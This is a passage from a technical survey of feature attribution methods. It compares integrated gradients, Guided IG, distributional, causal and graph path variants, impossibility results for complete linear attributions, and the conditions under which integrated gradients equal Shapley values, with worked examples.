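It does not satisfy linearity. On a fixed path, the attributions for a sum of two models add up because their slopes do. Guided IG may follow one path for the first model, another for the second and a third for their sum. Suppose two features go from 0 to 1, and the feature with the smaller slope moves first:

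| Model | Moves first | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + 2x_1$ | $x_2$ | 3 | 0 |
| $3x_2$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 3 |
| $x_1x_2 + 2x_1 + 3x_2$ | $x_1$ | 2 | 4 |

The third model is the sum of the first two, but its Guided IG attributions are 2 and 4 instead of 3 and 3. Adding $3x_2$ reverses the order in which the features move, so the credit for $x_1x_2$ passes from $x_1$ to $x_2$. With IG, the attributions for the sum are 2.5 and 3.5, which equal the totals for the two parts. Mixtures of path methods are linear because their weights are the same for every model. Guided IG is not such a mixture, so the theorems that represent linear methods this way, including Friedman's, do not apply to it.

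The example also suggests why Guided IG produces cleaner pictures. The feature that moves last gets credit for the whole interaction, and it is the one to which the model is already more sensitive. Some of the sharper focus may therefore come from the rule for ordering the features rather than from removing noise.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared Guided IG with IG on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by following closed paths from an image through random points and back. They define the correct attribution for such a path as zero for every pixel, since each route and its reverse cancel. On three networks, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a fifth to a quarter of IG's. This supports the claim about noise, if we accept this definition.

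They also measured how well attributions pick out the object people had marked in each picture, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one ImageNet network, the score rose from 0.655 with IG to 0.712 with Guided IG. For a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Guided IG with 20 anchors scored 0.863 on the retinal photographs, so the method needed to stay near the straight line on those images.

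### Paths through distributions

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, object to evaluating the model at single points. In one test, they placed a small bump in a two-feature function and moved it in a circle around the baseline. IG's attributions at a distant input changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that input, although the function near the input had not changed. Their method, Reveal-IG, reduces this effect by averaging the model's output over a cloud of inputs at each step.

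For images, the path starts at a broad noise distribution and ends at a narrow distribution around the actual image. Each pixel has a mean and a standard deviation, and its attribution is the sum of the effects of changing the two. For the one-feature model $f = x^2$, the average output under a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. With an input of 2, if the mean goes from 0 to 2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25, this average rises from 1 to 4.0625. The feature's attribution is therefore 3.0625, the sum of 4 from the change in mean and −0.9375 from the change in standard deviation.

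Completeness therefore holds for the average output, not for $f(x)$. Linearity and dummy also hold for the standard version, because the clouds don't depend on the model and each feature varies independently. An alternative version chooses the final spread based on how much noise the model tolerates, which brings back the problem with linearity.

For tabular data, the method starts from each feature's distribution in the training data and gradually gives more weight to values near the actual one. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees. But it draws each feature independently, so the samples still include 25-year-olds with 35 years of work experience.

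Murphy and Shrestha compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Two of their scores subtract a deletion score from an insertion score, ranking pixels either by positive attribution only or by size regardless of sign. A third measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the object. The comparison includes Blur IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the image, and integrated decision gradients, which give more weight to parts of the path where the output changes quickly. Higher is better throughout:

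| Method | Positive pixels | Size only | Share on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.518 |
| Guided IG | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.579 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.614 |
| Blur IG | 0.085 | 0.199 | 0.566 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.596 |

Reveal-IG has a large lead on the first score, but Blur IG is slightly ahead on the second and integrated decision gradients lead on the third. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did better than Reveal-IG at identifying which features push a prediction up or down. Reveal-IG's attributions changed less under small changes to the input, but each attribution took about 1.5 seconds on one of these datasets, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG and KernelSHAP. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that the user must now choose a family of distributions instead of a baseline.

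### Paths with causal structure

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the model at the same points as IG but divides the credit differently. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and each unit of work experience raises income by 0.8 units. Both features go from 0 to 1, and so does the score. IG gives all the credit to income. Causal IG gives 0.8 to experience, for its effect through income, and leaves 0.2 for the part of the rise in income that experience does not explain.

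The user has to supply a graph showing which features cause which, and a second model estimates the strength of each link. The method still satisfies completeness, and it satisfies linearity and implementation invariance as long as the graph and the estimated links stay the same. Symmetry holds only if the two features have matching positions in both the graph and the model. Michiels and colleagues deliberately give up dummy, since experience gets credit even though the loan model ignores it. Experience has a trace of zero, so the method is also not covered by Zhang and colleagues' theorem, even though the path is straight.

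Michiels and colleagues built synthetic datasets with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal effects. For features with no causes of their own, causal IG ranked the effects almost perfectly and ran much faster than a causal version of the Shapley value. It was also the best method for finding the genes that control others in simulated cells. In real blood cells treated with interferon, an immune signal, causal IG gave higher ranks than IG did to the responding genes that control others, but IG gave higher ranks to the genes whose activity changed most.

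These tests measure how well a method finds causes in the world, which IG was not designed to do. Michiels and colleagues describe their method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and do not recommend it for debugging. The 0.8 would mislead a lender who wants to know whether a model uses experience.

### Paths on a graph

Some data, such as graphs, have no straight line between two points. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a scientific paper, and a graph neural network may classify a paper using its own features and those of the papers it is linked to. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, choose a baseline node as far as possible from the node they want to explain, and follow every shortest path between the two. At each step they multiply the difference in features between neighbouring nodes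 by the model's gradient, and they add up the results over all the paths.

The paper states that the method satisfies dummy, linearity, implementation invariance, sensitivity and symmetry, but not completeness. It instead proves "path-wise completeness", meaning that the attributions sum to the change in output added up over all the paths. With two shortest paths, this is twice the actual change. The result holds only for a continuous integral, but the method takes finite jumps. For $f = x^2$ and a single jump from 0 to 1, the slope at the start is 0, so the formula gives 0 although the output rises by 1. The steps cannot be made smaller, because a graph has no points between neighbouring nodes.

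On four synthetic datasets with known answers, the nodes the method selected overlapped with the correct ones by 0.10 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match. IG never exceeded 0.07 with any of three baselines. On three real datasets, removing the selected nodes lowered the predicted probability by only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and IG did slightly better on one of them. Simpson and colleagues changed both the path and the baseline, so these results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

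### Comparing explanations

The straight line is also a choice, but everyone who uses IG makes the same one. If two analysts use IG with the same baseline, a difference between their attributions reflects a difference between the models or inputs. If they choose their own paths, one may report a share of 1/3 and the other 1/2 for the same feature of the same model, and both sets of attributions will be complete. Guided IG makes comparison harder even for a single analyst. When a lender retrains its model, the path changes too, so a feature's attribution can change because of the new model or the new path. A transport path avoids this problem, but it depends on a generative model whose own biases can affect the explanation.

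Defenders of new paths usually cite test scores, but a deletion score depends only on the order of the features. If one path gives two features 0.6 and 0.4 of a change of 1, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both paths get the same score despite the different shares. Different scores can also favour different methods. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared IG with Guided IG without anchors on photographs from Open Images, using a black and a white baseline for both methods. Guided IG agreed better with the objects people had marked, by 0.625 to 0.572, but IG did better, by 0.694 to 0.634, on a test of how well the network recognised the picture from the highlighted regions alone.

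Agreement with marked objects is also a weak guide because a method that never runs the network can outscore IG. On Open Images, a simple edge detector, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, scored 0.606, while IG with a black baseline scored 0.557.

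## The case against relying on complete and linear attributions

IG and the baseline Shapley value are both complete and linear, as are most methods that use other paths. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, argue that for many purposes these shared properties cause more problems than the choice between the methods. People often use attributions to predict how a model will respond to a small change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a rich enough class of models, no complete and linear attribution can guarantee better predictions than a coin toss.

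### A question as a test

Suppose a lender has refused an applicant, who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test of whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's current income. The applicant sees only the attributions and applies some rule to them, such as concluding that the score rises with income if income has a positive attribution.

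Two probabilities measure the quality of the rule. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For each, Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis, because the applicant doesn't know which of them the lender uses. A coin toss scores 1/2 on both, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. Guessing therefore always achieves a total of 1, and the main theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat it:

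$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Four simple models show why. Each depends only on income, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input. The output follows a straight line between the points in the table.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
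| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

IG and the Shapley value both attribute the whole change from 0 to 1 to income. Models A and B both have an attribution of 1, but near the input A rises and B falls. A rule that predicts "rises" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1 is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$. In model C, small changes in income have no effect, although the attribution is also 1. Model D matches A between 0.8 and 1.2, but its attribution is 0.

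The general proof likewise starts from any behaviour near the input and adds linear pieces further away, with slopes chosen to produce whatever attribution we like. It requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, and a class of models rich enough to contain every function that has the chosen behaviour near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions when the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear. Linear models cannot, and for them the attribution does reveal the slope.

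### How often attributions mislead

A worst-case theorem does not show how common models like B are. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider the models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. They conclude that the signs disagree for more than a quarter of the models. This result depends on the baselines averaging zero, which their calculation assumes but their proposition does not state. For $n = 2$, the signs disagree for 31% of the models when the baselines are −0.8 and 0.8 equally often, but for about 2% when the only baseline is 0.8.

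The experiments cover five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three collections of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starts and computed attributions for 20 test inputs. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature gives a higher output. The other was to decide whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, the researchers ran the networks on 20 copies of each input, moving one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

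Shapley values and IG did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against IG than they look, because IG with a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, and most pixels in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, are black.

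Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate how many runs are needed to check ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, assuming the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. For a single feature such as income, a few runs at nearby values are often enough.

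They also state that the plain gradient answers the sensitivity question perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood. This is true only if the neighbourhood's size can depend on the model, as it does in their proof. For any fixed size, a network can be flat at the input and steep right beside it.

### Changes that a linear method cannot detect

A game with 10 players consists of 1,024 numbers, one for each coalition, and the Shapley value reduces them to 10. The Shapley value is linear, so the games whose Shapley values are all zero form a space of 1,014 dimensions. We can add any of these games to another game without changing that game's Shapley values.

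The model $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, with two features that each go from 0 to 1, gives one such game. Its output is 1 if exactly one feature has switched and 0 otherwise. Both features have a Shapley value of zero, and IG agrees because the function is multilinear. Yet switching just one of them back to its baseline value changes the output from 0 to 1.

This undermines a common reading of Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer-drug trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. That inference would be wrong in the two-feature example, even though the question is about removing a whole criterion rather than making a small change.

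In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how these undetectable changes affect rankings. They score a ranking by adding the players one at a time, starting from the top, and summing the coalition's worth after each addition. This resembles the insertion test for images. They prove that with three or more players, the possible rankings can be divided into at least two groups so that any game can be changed to move its highest-scoring ranking into any group without changing its Shapley values.

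Li and colleagues also give an example of two four-player games in which ranking the players by Shapley value produces the best possible order for each game. When the games are added together, their Shapley values also add, but the resulting order is the worst of all 24, scoring −30 while the best order scores 0. They found this example instantly by random search.

Nonlinear methods also reduce the 1,024 values of a 10-player game to 10 numbers, so they give many different games the same attributions. The objection to linearity is that a change that doesn't affect the attributions in one game doesn't affect them in any game, however large the change is.

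### Nonlinear alternatives

Li and colleagues fit an additive game to the worths of all the coalitions. An additive game consists of a constant plus one number per player, and that number is the player's attribution. The $p$-norm method minimises the sum of the $p$-th powers of the absolute errors, and the ∞-norm method minimises the largest absolute error. For $p$ above 1, including ∞, these methods satisfy dummy and symmetry, and they never give a negative attribution to a player who never lowers a coalition's worth. With three or more players, the method is linear only at $p = 2$, where it gives the Banzhaf value, which is a player's average marginal contribution with every coalition weighted equally.

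The $p$-norm methods also violate completeness. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature going from 0 to 1, the 2-norm method gives each feature 1/4, so the total is 3/4 instead of 1.

Another nonlinear method, the egalitarian least core, is complete. Among attributions that add up to the total change, it minimises the largest amount by which any coalition's total attribution falls short of its worth. It breaks ties by choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Li and colleagues prove that it also satisfies the other axioms that the $p$-norm methods keep.

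They compared six nonlinear methods with 11 linear ones, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values, on tree-based models for 12 datasets. A nonlinear method had the highest ranking score on 10 datasets. The 5-norm method beat every linear method on eight, while the egalitarian least core did so on five. Much of the improvement may therefore depend on giving up completeness as well as linearity. The margins ranged from 27.27 against 24.53 on one dataset to 3.38 against 3.37 on another. The comparison didn't include IG.

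Three of the same researchers, Li, Yu and Low (2026), take a more direct approach in *TreeGrad-Ranker*. Their method searches for a set of features that alone keep a decision tree's output high and whose removal makes it low. It then ranks features by their average gradient along the search. The method satisfies the dummy and symmetry axioms but not linearity. On nine datasets, it clearly beat linear methods on the insertion test and was competitive on the deletion test. The search objective is closely related to these two tests, so the results are weak evidence that the method would help with other tasks.

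Dropping linearity does not avoid Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Models A to D each depend on only one feature. If absent features take their baseline values, every method in this subsection attributes the whole change in output to that feature. Guided IG does the same. A and B therefore still have identical attributions, so a user cannot tell them apart.

### Accounting for a change and predicting behaviour

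The attributions in the table are still correct. Moving income from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1 in models A, B and C and left it unchanged in D, as the attributions show. They account for a change that has already been specified. An insurer explaining a customer's premium needs only that, because the premium at some third income doesn't matter.

Belahcen and Mussard also use attributions in this way. They take an input and an altered version that gets a different prediction, and divide the difference in output among the features that changed. Both endpoints are known, so the attributions don't have to predict anything.

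Complete and linear attributions can mislead people who treat them as advice on how to change an input. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) gives the example of $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, a smooth bump with its peak at 0, and a user who wants to lower the output. With the baseline at the peak, the IG attribution is negative for every other input because the output is lower there. At $x = 2$ it is about −0.98. A user who reads the minus sign as advice to reduce $x$ and moves from 2 to 1 raises the output from 0.02 to 0.37.

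The theorem limits what users can infer from attributions, but IG and the Shapley value still satisfy completeness and linearity together. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Restricted classes of models

Users can infer more from an explanation if they know that the model is simple. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other data points that the prediction alone would allow. It shows that Shapley values averaged over baselines from the data are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. Plain gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, even if the slopes have a known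 limit, but become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slopes can change. For the unrestricted classes, collecting explanations for any finite number of inputs doesn't help.

Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and let $d$ be the distance from baseline to input. A feature's IG attribution divided by the feature's change from baseline is its average slope along the line, and its slope at the input can differ from this average by at most $\beta d/2$. With an average slope of 1 and a distance of 1, as in models A and B, any $\beta$ below 2 guarantees that the output rises with income at the input. Model B's slope jumps from 1.5 to −1, so no finite $\beta$ satisfies the assumption. The same is true of any ReLU network with a kink, so the guarantee does not apply to many of the networks people explain with IG.

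Being informative is also a weak requirement, since an explanation can meet it by ruling out some behaviour in a tiny region. Günther and colleagues regard it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They think uninformative explanations can still have a role in debugging, where a false lead does little harm, but not in settings such as legal disputes, where people need to rely on the conclusions.

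### Axioms and the user's purpose

The axiomatic case for IG or the Shapley value is what *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) calls an argument by derivation. The first step is to argue that any good measure of some intuitive idea must have certain properties, and the second is to prove that only one measure has them. A uniqueness theorem proves the second step, but the first needs a separate argument based on what the user wants to know.

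Bordt and colleagues doubt that attribution methods have such an argument. The methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ widely, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. By contrast, several independent definitions of what a computer can calculate turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they capture the intended idea.

Whether attributions should be complete also depends on the question. The insurer needs completeness, but an applicant deciding whether to earn more or pay off debts needs to know how much the score would change in each case. Those two changes need not add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline applicant's score.

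## When integrated gradients equal Shapley values

For some models, IG and the baseline Shapley value give identical attributions, so someone who wants a complete attribution doesn't always have to choose between them. The two methods agree for every baseline and input on only a few models. They agree on more models if the baseline is fixed, and on more still if the input is fixed too.

### Models without interactions

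In an additively separable model, the score is the sum $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, with one curve $f_i$ for each feature. For example, a credit score might be the sum of an income curve that levels off and an age curve that rises and then falls.

Sun and Sundararajan show that linearity, dummy and completeness allow only one attribution for an additive model, which is a sum of one-feature curves $f_j(x_j)$. Linearity lets us attribute the change in each curve separately. The dummy axiom gives every feature other than $j$ zero attribution for $f_j$, so by completeness feature $j$ gets the whole change, $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$. IG and the Shapley value satisfy all three axioms, so they can differ only in how they attribute interactions between features.

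### Owen's multilinear extension

Multilinear functions such as $x_1x_2$ do contain interactions, yet the two methods still agree on them. The reason goes back to 1972, when the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to extend a game from coalitions to probabilities. Suppose each player $j$ joins with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. The expected worth of the resulting coalition is

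$$F(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)$$

The two products together give the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join. Owen called $F$ the multilinear extension of the game. If every probability is 0 or 1, we know who joins, and $F$ is the worth of that coalition.

Owen proved that the Shapley value is the integral of the slope of $F$ along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal:

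$$\phi_i(v) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

For example, suppose two workers earn 2 and 3 on their own and 9 together. Then $F = 2p_1 + 3p_2 + 4p_1p_2$. The slope for the first worker is $2 + 4p_2$, which equals $2 + 4t$ on the diagonal and averages 4. The first worker's Shapley value is also 4, the average of the 2 they add when joining first and the 6 they add when joining second.

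To see why this works in general, note that $F$ is linear in each $p_i$. Its slope is therefore player $i$'s expected marginal contribution. On the diagonal, every other player has joined with probability $t$, so the slope is, as *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes it out,

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

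Only the weights in front of the bracket depend on $t$. Their integrals are a standard result, which Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors*, identify as the basis of Owen's proof:

$$\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}\, dt = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

The right side is the weight in Shapley's formula for a coalition of size $s$.

We can also think of $t$ as a player's random arrival time, as in the earlier argument about crowds. That argument needed many small players, but this formula is exact for any number of players because $F$ averages over all the coalitions that might be present at time $t$. We can use the formula to estimate Shapley values by drawing $t$ at random, letting each other player join with probability $t$, and recording the marginal contribution. *DU-Shapley* (2023) uses this as a comparison method.

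### Where the difference comes from

For a model, the worths $v(S)$ are the outputs at the corners of the box between baseline and input. Let $t_i$ be the fraction of the way from baseline to input that feature $i$ has moved. Replacing the probabilities in Owen's formula with these fractions gives a function $M$ that equals $f$ at every corner and is multilinear in between. By Owen's theorem, the baseline Shapley value of $f$ is always the IG attribution of $M$.

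If $f$ is multilinear, $M$ and $f$ are the same function, so the two methods agree. Otherwise, since IG is linear, the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f) - \phi_i(f) = \mathrm{IG}_i(f - M)$$

The function $f - M$ is zero at every corner. The whole difference therefore comes from the way the model bends between the corners.

For example, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ are equal when each feature is 0 or 1. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, they therefore have the same interpolation, $x_1x_2$, and the same Shapley values, 1/2 each. IG also gives 1/2 each for $x_1x_2$, but it gives 2/3 and 1/3 for $x_1^2x_2$. The differences, 1/6 and −1/6, are the IG attributions of $x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2$.

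This matters for features that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose $x_1$ records whether an applicant has a guarantor and $x_2$ whether the applicant has a job. Networks that compute $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ give every possible applicant the same score, but their IG attributions differ. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the networks differ at feature values like 0.5, which IG uses.

One remedy is to apply IG to the interpolation instead of the network. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022; Art Owen, not Guillermo) consider this in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* but reject it because it takes too much computation. With $m$ yes/no features, the interpolation needs up to $2^m$ model outputs. Their model of house prices in Bangalore has 36 such features, so it could need about 69 billion outputs. They also consider letting each yes/no feature jump from 0 to 1 partway along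 the line. But if several features jump at the same point, the result depends on their order, and averaging over all the orders again takes exponential time. They therefore treat the yes/no features as ordinary numbers between 0 and 1 when applying IG to the network.

### Agreement between every pair of points

IG and the baseline Shapley value still agree if we add an additively separable function to a multilinear one, since both methods are linear. Conversely, Sun and Sundararajan prove that if the two methods agree on $f$ for every baseline and input, then $f$ is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one.

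Their proof starts with two features. Let $g = \partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$, the rate at which the slope in one feature changes as the other moves. The diagonal from baseline to input divides the rectangle between them into an upper-left and a lower-right triangle. One route along the edges raises $x_2$ first, up the left edge, and the other raises it last, up the right edge. By Stokes' theorem, moving the path from the first route to the diagonal changes the credit to $x_2$ by the integral of $g$ over the upper-left triangle, and moving it from the diagonal to the second route changes the credit by the integral over the lower-right triangle. The Shapley value is the average of the credits on the two edge routes, and IG is the credit on the diagonal, so they are equal exactly when the two triangles have the same integral.

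We now cut the rectangle into four equal quarters. The diagonal runs through the lower-left and upper-right quarters, and the methods also agree on each of these. Subtracting these two quarters from the whole leaves the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so $g$ has the same integral over both. This means that shifting a rectangle right by its own width and down by its own height doesn't change the integral of $g$ over it. By repeating this shift with ever smaller rectangles, we find that $g$ has the same value at any two points where one is to the lower right of the other. Any two points have a third to the lower right of both, so $g$ is constant.

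If $g$ is constant, then $f = c\,x_1x_2 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$. With more features, we can hold all but two fixed and repeat the argument. The interaction between features $i$ and $j$ may depend on the other features, as it does in $x_1x_2x_3$, but not on $x_i$ or $x_j$. Only sums of a multilinear function and an additively separable function have this property.

A regression with the terms $x_1^2$, $x_2^3$ and $x_1x_2$ therefore qualifies, but one with the term $x_1^2x_2$ does not, because its mixed derivative, $2x_1$, changes with $x_1$. The log-odds in a logistic regression without interaction terms qualify, but the probability does not.

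Integrated gradients equal Shapley values between every pair of points on a ReLU network only if the network has no interactions. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the network cannot contain a term like $x_1x_2$. The proof assumes a continuous mixed derivative, which a network with kinks may lack, but we can smooth the network by averaging it over small shifts of the input. If the two methods give the same attributions between every pair of points on the original network, they also do so on the smoothed version, so the conclusion still holds.

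Where the methods agree, each also has the other's advantages. IG satisfies demand monotonicity on these functions because the Shapley value does. If the function is purely multilinear, the credit the Shapley value gives a feature also does not change in total when the feature is split into parts that the model adds together, because $(a+b)\,x_2$ is still multilinear in $a$, $b$ and $x_2$. Nonlinear changes of scale remain a problem for IG because they can make a multilinear function no longer multilinear.

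### Paths and orders

Sun and Sundararajan prove that, on multilinear functions, every monotone path method gives the same attributions as some weighted average of marginal contributions over orders of the features. The weights can depend on the baseline and the input, but not on the function.

We can find the weights by again treating fractions as probabilities. Suppose that at time $t$ the path has moved feature $j$ a fraction $\gamma_j(t)$ of the way from baseline to input. Let each feature switch from baseline to input at an independent random time, so that feature $j$ has switched by time $t$ with probability $\gamma_j(t)$. The weight of an order is the probability that the features switch in that order. On the straight line, the switching times all have the same distribution, so every order is equally likely and the result is the Shapley value.

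On the path $x_2 = x_1^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, feature 1 has switched by time $t$ with probability $t$, and feature 2 with probability $t^2$. Feature 1 therefore switches last with probability $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$. For the function $x_1x_2$, the last feature to switch gets all the credit, so feature 1 gets 1/3, which is also the area under the curve.

For a multilinear model, choosing a path therefore means choosing how much weight to give each order. A path method generally needs the model's slopes inside the box, but here the outputs at the corners are enough.

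### Dividing a purchasing bill

In the earlier example of the importing firm, spending is the product of the amount, the foreign price and the exchange rate, which go from $(4, 1, 1)$ to $(5, 12, 1.5)$. The product is multilinear, so we can work out the attributions by changing one input at a time in each of the six orders:

| Order of changes | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
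| Amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| Price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 |
| Price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| Rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 |
| Rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |
| Average | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

Each row adds up to 86, but the credit to price ranges from 44 to 82.5. IG gives the average without considering any orders. Along the straight line the price is $1 + 11t$ and the exchange rate is $1 + 0.5t$, so the amount, which rises by 1, gets

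$$\int_0^1 (1 + 11t)(1 + 0.5t)\, dt = 1 + 5.75 + 1.83 = 8.58$$

Formulas like this are common in business. For a product of two factors, each factor's attribution is its change times the average of the other factor's old and new values. Sun and Sundararajan suggest using this to compare an investment portfolio with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 100 dollars in shares that return 4%, and the portfolio has 150 dollars in shares that return 6%, so it earns 9 dollars instead of 4. The usual analysis attributes 2 dollars to investing more, 2 dollars to choosing better shares, and the remaining 1 dollar to the combination. IG and the Shapley value both split that remaining dollar equally, attributing 2.50 dollars to each factor.

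### Products of many features

A product of 20 features has about a million corners, but we don't need to evaluate them one by one. To find the Shapley value of feature $i$, Sun and Sundararajan group the other features' corners by how many features have switched. Let $X_k$ be the sum, over all ways to switch exactly $k$ of the other features, of the product of those features' values. Then

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!}\, X_k$$

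The algorithm builds the sums $X_k$ by adding one feature at a time. When it adds feature $j$, that feature is either switched or not, so

$$\text{new } X_k = x_j \cdot (\text{old } X_{k-1}) + x'_j \cdot (\text{old } X_k)$$

To find the price's attribution in the purchasing example, we start with $X_0 = 1$. Adding the amount, which goes from 4 to 5, gives $X_0 = 4$ and $X_1 = 5$. Adding the exchange rate, which goes from 1 to 1.5, gives $X_0 = 4$, $X_1 = 5 + 6 = 11$ and $X_2 = 7.5$. The weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum is 5.667. Multiplying by the price change of 11 gives 62.33, as before.

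With $n$ features, this takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ for each attribution. If the function is a sum of $N$ products, we can repeat the calculation for each product and add the results. This is fast unless $N is very large, and $N$ can be as large as $2^n$ for a general multilinear function of $n$ features.

IG can also compute Shapley values exactly for a multilinear function of $n$ features. The slope along the line is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n - 1$, and the Gauss–Legendre rule integrates such a polynomial exactly with $n/2$ points, rounded up. Captum uses 50 points by default, so it gives the Shapley values of any multilinear function with up to 100 features, apart from rounding errors.

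Wei and Wei report that QuadraSHAP, a 2026 method by Mohammadi and colleagues, uses this rule to compute all $n$ attributions for a product in about $n^2$ operations. Wei and Wei's own method computes one player's value exactly and estimates the others from their relation to it. In an example with 100 players, its errors were below 0.0000004 after about 18,000 operations. Sampling 100,000 random orders took about 40 million operations and left an error of 0.0008.

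### Agreement from one baseline

Analysts often use the same baseline for every input, such as a black image. The two methods then agree on more functions. We can find these functions by comparing how the methods divide a monomial, which is a product of powers such as $x_1^2x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that IG divides it in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features it contains.

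Take $x_1^a x_2^b$ with a baseline of zero. At the point $\alpha x$ on the line, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $a\,\alpha^{a+b-1} x_1^{a-1} x_2^b$. Multiplying by $x_1$ and integrating gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = a\,x_1^a x_2^b \int_0^1 \alpha^{a+b-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{a}{a+b}\, x_1^a x_2^b$$

For the Shapley value, the monomial stays at zero until its last feature switches. Each feature is equally likely to be last, so the exponents don't affect the attributions.

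Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 2. IG gives 100/101 of the output to $x_1$, since the calculation multiplies by $x_1$ a hundred times and by $x_2$ once. They find this fair and call the equal split "naive". But the exponents depend on the scale used to record the features. If we record $u = x_1^{100}$ instead of $x_1$, the same model becomes $ux_2$, and IG splits the output equally, as the Shapley value does.

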